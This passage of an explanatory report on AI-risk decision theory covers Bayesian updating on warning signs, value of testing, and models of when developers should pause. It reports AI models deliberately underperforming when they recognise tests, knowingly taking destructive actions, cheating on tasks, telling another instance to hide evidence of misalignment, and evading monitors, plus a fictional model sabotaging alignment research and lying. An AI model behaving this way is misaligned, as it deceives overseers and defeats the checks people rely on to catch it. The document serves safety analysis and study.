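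Gries and Naudé count I(T) as a cost incurred at launch, as if the company could avoid it by never launching. This is odd, because the company has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to launch, and a standard model would leave it out.

Gries and Naudé also calculate how long the company should expect to wait before the threshold is reached. The expected wait is finite only if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes on average. Suppose 60 percent of jumps are breakthroughs with an average size of 0.2, and the rest are backlashes with an average size of 0.3. The two cancel out, because 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3, and the expected wait is infinite. More frequent jumps have no clear effect in general, because they bring both more breakthroughs and more backlashes. Better prospects after launch can lead the company to launch earlier, and Gries and Naudé note that it may then release a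 prototype that still has safety risks.

They conclude that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, so a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba would be most likely to build it. But they put no figures for costs or profits into the model, and the formulas alone cannot show that a project is too expensive for anyone. They also suggest that governments could make companies postpone a launch by threatening their later profits. This suggestion fits the model better, because lower expected profit growth after launch raises k and therefore the threshold.

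A company with evidence of misalignment cannot use Gries and Naudé's model to decide whether to abandon its research. They mention giving up the research as one of the company's choices, but their equations only determine when to launch. In the model, a backlash can reduce profit, but the company never loses more than it spent on research. Waiting to launch also means continuing the research, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as the source of danger. A high threshold for launch would then prolong development and expose the company to more step hazard.

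The equations also leave out rivals, although Gries and Naudé describe AGI as possibly a winner-take-all prize. The company in their model can wait for the next breakthrough with no risk that someone else will launch first. If a rival were close behind, the option to wait would be worth less, and the company would have reason to launch at a lower profit.

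## What should a company do when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous?

The models of catastrophe so far assume that the company knows how large the danger is. An AI developer has to estimate the danger from tests and from the AI model's behaviour, and much of what it sees could have a harmless cause. *Ambiguous evidence* is an observation that could easily occur whether the AI model is misaligned or the cause is harmless, so it doesn't show which explanation is true. It can still change what the company should do, because it changes the probability that the AI model is misaligned.

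### From a warning sign to a probability

In a hypothetical example, a company initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerously misaligned. Then a warning sign appears. The company believes that 60 percent of misaligned models and 20 percent of sound ones would show this sign.

Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be misaligned and 900 would be sound. The sign would appear in 60 of the misaligned models and 180 of the sound ones, so 60 of the 240 models with the sign, or 25 percent, would be misaligned.

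Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model is misaligned, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is sound. Here it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds of misalignment rise from 1:9 to 3:9. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. If the sign had been absent, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, lowering the probability of misalignment to 5.3 percent.

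Suppose that continuing gains $20 billion if the model is sound and loses $100 billion if it is misaligned. (That is the company's own loss, and other people could lose far more.) Abandoning the model yields nothing. If p is the probability of misalignment, continuing has an expected value, in billions, of

20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p.

The expected value of continuing is zero when p is 20/120, or 16.7 percent. Continuing was worth +8 before the sign and −10 after it. A company that can only continue or abandon should therefore continue before the sign and abandon after it, even though the model is still three times as likely to be sound as misaligned.

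### What a test is worth

Now suppose the company can pause and run a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether the model is sound or misaligned. It will continue if the model passes and abandon it if the model fails. There is a 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 chance that the model is sound and passes, and a 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 chance that it is misaligned and passes anyway. The pause is therefore worth

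(0.675 × 20) − (0.025 × 100) = 11

before its cost. If the pause costs 3, the company expects +8, which beats both abandoning at 0 and continuing at −10. The *value of information* is how much better the expected result becomes if one can learn something before deciding. Here it is 11, because without the test the company would abandon the model and get nothing. A perfect test would be worth 15.

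A company with a test this good should have paused to run it even before the warning sign. At a 10 percent probability of misalignment, pausing has an expected value of 12.2 after its cost, compared with 8 for continuing. The sign does change what a company without a test should do.

With this test and a pause cost of 3, pausing is best when the probability of misalignment is between 5.4 and 53.6 percent. The next table shows what the company should do after the same warning sign if it had started with a different prior.

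| Probability before the sign | Probability after it | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 16.5 | 14.2 | Continue |
| 5% | 13.6% | 3.6 | 11.2 | Pause |
| 10% | 25.0% | −10.0 | 8.0 | Pause |
| 20% | 42.9% | −31.4 | 3.0 | Pause |
| 30% | 56.3% | −47.5 | −0.8 | Abandon |

At 25 percent, the company should pay up to 11 for the pause. If the pause costs more than 11, the company should abandon the model. Continuing is the worst of the three choices until the pause costs 21.

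The quality of the test matters too, and one kind of error is more harmful than the other. In the next table, the probability of misalignment is again 25 percent.

| Misaligned models that fail the test | Sound models that pass it | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 15.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 11.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 90% | 40% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.0 |

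The last test is worthless because the company would abandon the model whatever the result. Even a model that passed would still have an 18 percent chance of being misaligned, which is above the break-even point. The test in the fourth row fails most sound models, but it is still worth slightly more than the pause costs, because a model that passes is probably safe. A test that lets half the misaligned models through is worth less, even though it rarely fails a sound one.

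### Why the evidence is weak

Unlike the company in the example, real developers don't know how often sound and misaligned models each show the sign. Reports from 2025 and 2026 give several reasons those frequencies are hard to judge.

One source of ambiguity is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's findings from testing models for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied a training method that greatly reduced covert behaviour but did not eliminate it. They found the results hard to interpret because models were getting better at recognising the test environments. Apollo also found strong evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and evidence that the model underperformed on purpose. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had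 the highest rate of evaluation awareness the group had observed.

Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the evidence from a passed test. Suppose 40 percent of misaligned models recognise the test in the example and behave well until it is over. The test then catches only 54 percent of misaligned models instead of 90 percent. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 25 percent to 14.6 percent instead of 3.6 percent. The test is now worth 2, which is less than the pause costs, so the company should abandon the model without running the test. A failed test is still strong evidence of misalignment, with a likelihood ratio of 5.4 instead of 9. Repeating the test won't help much if the same models recognise it each time.

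Developers can partly correct for a model's awareness of being tested by searching its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, for remarks about tests. But Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, its published report on the model's capabilities and safety, that the model's awareness of evaluation and its reasoning about being graded are significant and "not always verbalized". A count of such remarks therefore gives only a minimum for how often the model is aware of being tested.

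The same card also contains stronger evidence. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This finding makes an innocent mistake less likely, which raises the likelihood ratio. But the model is pursuing the user's goal, so this is better evidence of recklessness than of hidden aims.

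Cheating causes a different problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

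| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They are estimates of capability, so they are better evidence of how much harm the model could do if it were misaligned than of whether it is misaligned. In the example, a developer in this position would be unsure about the loss of 100 as well as the 25 percent probability.

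Cheating is also a warning sign, but probably a weak one. A model may cheat because its training rewarded high scores, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This behavior is harder to explain without misalignment, so it should have a higher likelihood ratio.

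METR nevertheless found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI can catch and report fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In the original example, 60 percent of misaligned models and 20 percent of sound ones show the warning sign, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. If training taught misaligned models to hide the sign, so that only 20 percent showed it, a clean record would leave the probability at 10 percent. If only 10 percent showed it, a clean record would raise the probability to 11.1 percent.

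The evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model could also sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

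Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 of them. If they flag the newer model 40 times, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitors catching the same share, or 100 times with the monitors catching half that share. OpenAI has some grounds for preferring the first explanation, because its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely to break safety restrictions. The fall in flags is therefore still good news, but its likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than it would be if the monitors worked as well as before.

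Many published assessments also compare a new model with earlier ones. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. Anthropic had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". A finding like this can bring the estimated probability of misalignment for the new model close to the estimate for the old one, but not far below it. If the developer later becomes less sure about the old model, it should also become less sure about the new one. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's own "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

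Sometimes an evaluator gives no formal assessment, as when Apollo declined to give one for Claude Opus 4.6. A company should not count that as a pass, because a test without a result does not change the probability that the model is misaligned.

### If the company can't name a probability

A company may be able to give only a range for the probability that its AI system is misaligned, such as 10 to 40 percent, rather than a single number. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed one response in 1989. The company calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

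Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, a working paper that they published as an article in 2011, apply this rule to a company deciding when to quit. Revenue varies from year to year, and the company suspects that its usual forecast may be wrong. It gives a weight ε to that suspicion and, for that part, assumes the worst. If each year's revenue is independent of the last, the company should quit when revenue falls below the x* that solves

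(1 − β)G = x* − c + β(1 − ε) × E[max(x − x*, 0)],

where G is the value of quitting, c is the yearly running cost, β is today's value of 1 received next year, and E is the average under the usual forecast. The last term is the value of staying in case revenue recovers. Doubt shrinks this term, so the company quits sooner.

For example, suppose revenue is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, running costs are 100, β is 0.95 and quitting yields nothing. A company that trusts its forecast should stay until revenue falls below 37. If ε is 0.2, it should quit when revenue falls below 66. If ε is 1, it should quit as soon as it makes a loss, because it gives no value to the chance of recovery. Ambiguity makes the company quit sooner in this example, whereas greater volatility made a company wait longer in the earlier models.

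Doubt about what follows an exit, by contrast, makes a company quit later. If the company expects to receive 400 for quitting and ε is 0.2, it should quit when revenue falls below 102. If it also puts a weight of one half on receiving nothing, it should continue until revenue falls below 85. Miao and Wang conclude that when a company has both kinds of doubt, either can outweigh the other.

They use the same distinction to explain two results by Nishimura and Ozaki, who found that ambiguity makes people accept jobs sooner but makes companies postpone irreversible investments. Accepting a job at a known wage ends the worker's uncertainty, whereas a company that builds a factory remains unsure about its profits. Releasing an AI model resembles building the factory, so a developer that reasons this way should be slower to release a model it has doubts about.

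In the misalignment example, suppose the company knows only that the probability of misalignment after the warning sign is between 10 and 40 percent. The expected value of continuing could be as low as −28, while abandoning yields 0. Pausing to run the 90-percent-accurate test has an expected value of at least 3.8, after subtracting 3 for the test, so the company should pause.

Now suppose the company is also unsure how much it would lose by abandoning the model. It might lose nothing, or 30 if its staff and customers leave for good. Without a test, it should now continue, because the worst value of continuing is −28, compared with −30 for abandoning. If it has a test, it should still pause, even though it may have to abandon the model afterwards, because the worst value of pausing is then −8.8.

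The worst-case rule is weak because it considers only the bad end of the range. In the original example, where abandoning the model yields 0 for certain, a company that thinks the probability is most likely 5 percent but can't rule out 60 percent would have to abandon it, just as a company that knew nothing would. Someone also still has to choose the range, and that choice can determine whether the rule tells the company to abandon the model.

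### Do invented numbers help?

An obvious objection to this calculation is that its inputs are guesses. The 60 percent is not a measured frequency, because nobody has enough dangerously misaligned frontier models to count how often warning signs appear. Multiplying guesses to get "25 percent" can make an opinion look like a measurement. The calculation can also favour whoever picks the numbers, as the choice of valuation method did in Borison's gas-field example.

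One reply is to find the likelihood ratio at which the decision changes. With a prior of 10 percent, any sign with a ratio above 1.8 makes continuing worse than abandoning, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the ratio is 3 or 5. It only has to judge whether the sign is at least about twice as common in misaligned models as in sound ones. People can use evidence to argue about that judgement, for example by counting how often the sign appears in older models they have good reason to trust.

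The company can also try a range of values for each input and see whether its choice changes. Pausing was best at any probability of misalignment between 5.4 and 53.6 percent, so two executives who put the risk at 10 and 50 percent can agree to pause. The choice is more sensitive to the size of the loss. At a probability of 25 percent, the company should pause if a misaligned model would cost it up to 420, and abandon the model above that. A test that catches 90 percent of misaligned models still misses one in ten, and above 420 the expected loss from those misses outweighs the expected gain from continuing. The company would gain more from studying the possible loss or improving the test than from arguing over whether the probability is 20 or 30 percent.

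This doesn't fully answer the objection. If the plausible range for an important input includes the break-even point, the calculation can only show what the disagreement is about. People can also manipulate the calculation if the company estimates the likelihoods after seeing the evidence, because by then they know which numbers support the choice they prefer. Before running a test, the company should write down how often it expects sound and misaligned models to fail it.

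### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes a committee that faces this choice. The leading AI company in the scenario, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-4 to do most of its research. An older model detects that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add noise to it, as if it had been quietly sabotaging the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

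The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it can run more tests. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

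The two anomalies could each have a harmless explanation and still, together, raise the probability of misalignment above the break-even point, which is 16.7 percent in the worked example. Suppose the starting probability is 10 percent and each anomaly has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Either one alone would raise the probability to 15.1 percent, while both together would raise it to 22.1 percent. This assumes that the anomalies are independent, given whether the model is misaligned. If they share a harmless cause, such as Agent-4's own work on alignment, multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence.

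The members who call the evidence inconclusive are right, but they need a further argument to justify continuing. In the worked example, a 25 percent chance of misalignment was inconclusive but still too high to continue. Their other argument, about DeepCent, amounts to a claim that the company would lose a lot by stopping. Suppose it would lose A, rather than nothing, by abandoning the model. At a 25 percent chance of misalignment, the model fails the 90 percent test 30 percent of the time, so pausing is worth 8 − 0.3A. Continuing is still worth −10. The committee should therefore pause unless A is more than 60, which is three times the gain from a sound model.

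Continuing after a failed test would have an expected value of −70, so the committee should still continue if A is more than 70. Members who think that falling behind DeepCent would be this bad should say so, because better evidence from this test wouldn't change their vote. A shorter lead can also make the pause more harmful. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain.

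The chief executive suggests a compromise in which OpenBrain gives Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring but proceeds at almost full speed. In the ending where the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and has become more careful. Training that removes a warning sign may fix the underlying misalignment or only teach the model to hide it, so the absence of warning signs is weaker evidence of alignment after such training than before it. Similarly, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' chain of thought because such training could pressure a model to conceal its intentions.

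In the other ending, the committee's decision lets researchers gather better evidence. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another. An aligned model would have little reason to lie about its research, so these lies are much more likely if Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and the company loses its lead because of the slowdown.

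OpenBrain had lie detectors before the vote but ignored them because they raised too many false alarms. That could have been a mistake. In the worked example, a test that wrongly flagged 60 percent of sound models was still worth running because it caught 90 percent of misaligned ones. We can't tell whether OpenBrain's detectors were that good, because the scenario doesn't include how many lies they missed.

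The scenario can't show which vote would be right in a real company, because its writers decided in advance that Agent-4 was misaligned and that the investigation would succeed. They also think it "very plausible" that a real company would not catch such a model. A committee might then see no anomalies and have to judge how strongly a clean record suggests that the model is aligned.

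## When is a pause worth its cost, and when should it begin?

In the worked example of the previous section, the company should pause because it has a good test and a model to run it on. Without the test, the pause would cost 3 and the company would learn nothing. The case for a longer pause in AI development likewise depends on where knowledge about safety comes from.

A company learns some things over time whatever it does, for example when an outside researcher publishes a better test. It can learn others only if it puts staff and chips into safety research. It may learn the rest only by building the stronger system or letting customers use it, in which case a pause would not help it learn them.

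A company that learns only from use could try a small release. In the example, a sound model gains 20, a misaligned one loses 100, and the probability of misalignment is 25 percent. Suppose the company releases the model to a tenth of its customers, finds out whether it is sound, and then either releases it to everyone or withdraws it. If harm is proportional to use, a misaligned model costs 10, and the company expects

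(0.75 × 20) − (0.25 × 10) = 12.5.

That is better than the 8 the company expected from pausing to run the test. But if a misaligned model can do all its damage from a small release, the loss is still 100. The company then expects −10, the same as from a full release, so the trial has no value.

As Gan summarises them, two economics papers study the adoption of a technology while society learns about its harms: *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) and *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025). *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) compares policies across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers and shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, which is useful to anyone who doesn't know which kind of learning to expect. Gan assumes that safety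 research produces knowledge, but that nobody knows how much protection a month of it provides.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

Gan builds a numerical scenario from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group behind *AI 2027* published in August 2026. It proposes four rules that a government could impose on AI developers:

- **A temporary pause.** Developers use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models.
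- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to safety research. Developers must publish the code and results of that research, so they gain little by passing off other work as safety research.
- **A lag.** Developers may use AI models in their own research only if those models finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the company must keep it below, say, 1 percent a month.

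The AI Futures Project thinks the cap would be the best option if done well, because it slows development only where that reduces risk. It would also be the hardest to run, since the estimates are subjective and companies will pressure the assessors.

Gan models one lab during the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab divides it among customers (45 percent at full speed), capability research (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent). Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which protects all later models:

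hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, both from running the current model and from advancing to a stronger one.

A regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

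Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how fast the lab can learn:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. The lab must therefore halve the hazard about 5.84 times.
3. With all its computing power in safety research, it needs 2.94 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total.
4. It has 18 + 12 = 30 months.
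5. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 percent to 100 percent speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. The figure of 0.57 is also too generous, since a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety never develops the final model.

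### Learning first and developing later

Gan proposes a plan that comes close to this limit. The lab stops development for the first year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of the lab's computing power a year earlier takes only one-eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety.

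Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the lab halves the hazard about 2.8 times in the first year and 4.0 times during development. It needs one more halving than in the calculation above because an advancing lab also faces step hazard, which doubles the total in this scenario. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear whether any plan would work.

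At a research productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes normal productivity. At 0.69, the chance at full speed would be higher than 75 percent.

The lab can also learn for a shorter time or leave more computing power for customers. The next table compares three versions of the plan. The last column uses the scenario's assumed productivity of 1.

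| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Five-year service value lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put 5% into safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

A plan that serves no customers for 30 months loses only 13 percent because services grow very quickly in the model. At full speed, the first five years are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two, so most of the value comes after the plan has ended. Over two years, customers lose everything under the first plan and about half under the other two. These figures measure losses to customers, not to the company. The model leaves out the possibility that a real developer's customers could go elsewhere if it sold nothing for 30 months.

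These numbers are based on judgement. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that capping risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for such a pause to have that effect, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate nobody has measured.

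The guess about the chance of catastrophe at full speed matters much less than the guess about whether early knowledge still applies to later models. Gan finds the same limits of 0.57 and 0.69 when that chance is 5 percent instead of 75, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. But if half of the early knowledge becomes useless along the way, the first plan in the table needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even if research is as productive as assumed. The model also includes the rival only as a fixed deadline, so the rival cannot respond to what the lab does.

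### An early pause or a late one?

Gan also derives a rule for whether another month of pause reduces the total danger. Let A be the hazard still ahead, added up over the rest of development. Let m be the safety knowledge the lab gains in a month of pause, and w the monthly hazard of the model it already has. If the lab afterwards resumes the path it would have followed anyway, the month is worthwhile when

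m × A > w.

At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab keeps 5 percent of its computing power in safety research, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002. A one-month pause then reduces the hazard ahead by 0.119 and adds 0.002, for a net reduction of 0.117. Later in the scenario, the current model is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent, so by month 15.9 of the 18, a pause no longer helps.

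The lab can do better by moving the computing power it used for capability research into safety. It then learns 2.16 times as fast, and a pause helps until month 16.7. If it instead gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and a pause helps only until month 14.8. If it learns nothing (m = 0), every month of pause adds danger.

That last result has an exception, because a lab that pauses early keeps acquiring chips and can later move faster through the most dangerous levels of capability. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. This assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. Others fear that it does, and the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast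 burst of progress when the agreement ends.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late than early. It argues that the late stage of development is the most dangerous, and that the smarter AI systems available by then could help with safety research. The next table shows how far the case for waiting depends on research becoming more productive. Gan adjusts each rule to delay some level of capability by up to a year, and calculates how many percentage points the rule takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

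| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Productivity triples during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |
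| Only older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |

The ceiling is the best of these rules if research becomes more productive, and the worst if research is weak. In Gan's simulation, a lab under the ceiling slows down only once continuing at full speed becomes too dangerous. When research is weak, the lab then spends many extra months with a dangerous model, so a monthly limit can increase the total risk. The low score in the first column reflects this late response, since a lab that learned for a year first could meet the same ceiling with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.

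Both pauses in the table stop capability research for the same length of time. At the assumed productivity, though, a pause does over four times as much good when the lab moves its researchers' computing power into safety as when it gives everything to customers.

Gan also works out when to begin a 12-month pause of the more effective kind. The best month depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and on how much early knowledge survives to the end of development.

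| Productivity at the end | Knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once (points) | Reduction from the best start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Rising productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, because a later pause gives no protection against earlier hazards. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also loses its value, and even then the gain is just 3.1 points. In this scenario, a lab that doesn't know which row applies loses little by starting the pause immediately.

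A monthly ceiling on the hazard can change whether and when to pause. With the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, about three times the original one, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, too little of the knowledge would survive to protect the final models, and after that the hazard would already have passed the ceiling. At the original ceiling, no start date works, because the lab goes back to spending only 5 percent on safety after the pause.

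Month 0 in these tables is when an AI that fully automates coding arrives, and the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around then. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start now. Starting earlier could use up some of the lead over China, but by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, development may have passed more dangerous ones. They all favour trying moderate measures immediately, such as requiring companies to devote between 5 and 20 percent of their computing power to safety.

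### What delay costs

Gan counts the services that customers lose during a delay, but a delay may also cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. An AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years to live on average without such an AI. With it, their death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

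(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent.

In the online discussion *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous*, a critic calls the paper a list of justifications for people who would sacrifice most of humanity to extend a few lives. But the model shows only what would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It also compares launching immediately with never launching, whereas a company considering a pause can launch later.

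Bostrom therefore adds safety progress to the model. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a launch now has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that 2.5 percent of people die each year from other causes. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, someone alive today has a 0.975 × 0.55 = 0.536 chance of surviving a year's wait and the launch. That is better than the 0.5 chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting is worthwhile. If research reduces the risk by only a fiftieth each year, the chance is 0.975 × 0.51 = 0.497, and an immediate launch is better.

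Repeating the calculation each year gives the best total delay. It is zero if the risk falls by 2 percent a year, nine years if it falls by 10 percent, and four years if it falls by 50 percent. Bostrom also finds that waiting is pointless if the risk falls slowly and soon becomes unnecessary if it falls fast. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly, and in the most extreme cases the best choice is never to launch. Valuing the near future more than the distant future also lengthens the delay, unless life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer.

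Bostrom then distinguishes the time before the system is built from the time between its completion and release. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after completion, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. For many settings, the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for a few months or years before release. It can even be worth speeding up development to reach this productive period sooner.

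This seems to contradict Gan's result that the lab should usually learn first. The results differ partly because Bostrom assumes researchers learn most once they have the finished system, and partly because AI in his main model causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it. In Gan's scenario, a finished model is dangerous even if the lab runs it without releasing it. The state hazard at the end of full-speed development is about 0.6 a month, so pausing then for even one month would carry a chance of catastrophe of more than 40 percent. A company planning to pause late should therefore have good evidence that it can contain a finished but unreleased model.

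The harm done by a delay also depends on whose lives are counted. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and little from a delay. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. If only existing people count, very long delays do a lot of harm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a worldwide halt might have to last decades before researchers know how to proceed safely. At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 53 percent of the people alive at the start would die during a 30-year halt. Someone who expects almost certain extinction without the halt could still accept those deaths.

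A company can decide how long to pause as test results come in. Bostrom also models a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the finished system is and thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. Whenever researchers have reduced the risk by another 20 percent, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best policy is usually to launch within a year or two if the system keeps passing, and to wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

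## Whose losses enter the calculation?

The $100 billion loss in the misalignment example is a *private loss*, which is what the company and its owners would lose in a catastrophe. The *social loss* is what everyone would lose, including people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk. Owners may therefore rationally make a choice that is reckless toward everyone else.

Suppose the social loss is $10,000 billion and nothing else changes. The break-even probability of misalignment falls from 16.7 percent to 20/10,020, or about 0.2 percent. A clean result on the 90-percent-accurate test lowered the probability of misalignment from 25 to 3.6 percent. At that probability, resuming work has an expected value of about +$16 billion for the company and −$338 billion for society. The model would have to pass three independent tests of this kind before resuming had a positive expected value for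 society.

Society also gains more than the company does from a sound model, because customers usually pay less than the product is worth to them. If the social gain were 100 times the company's gain, just as the social loss is 100 times the company's loss, the break-even probability would again be 16.7 percent. After one clean result, society should want the company to resume if the social gain is above 370, which is more than 18 times the company's gain. Owners and society disagree because the company receives a larger share of the gains than it bears of the losses.

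### Why the owners' loss has a ceiling

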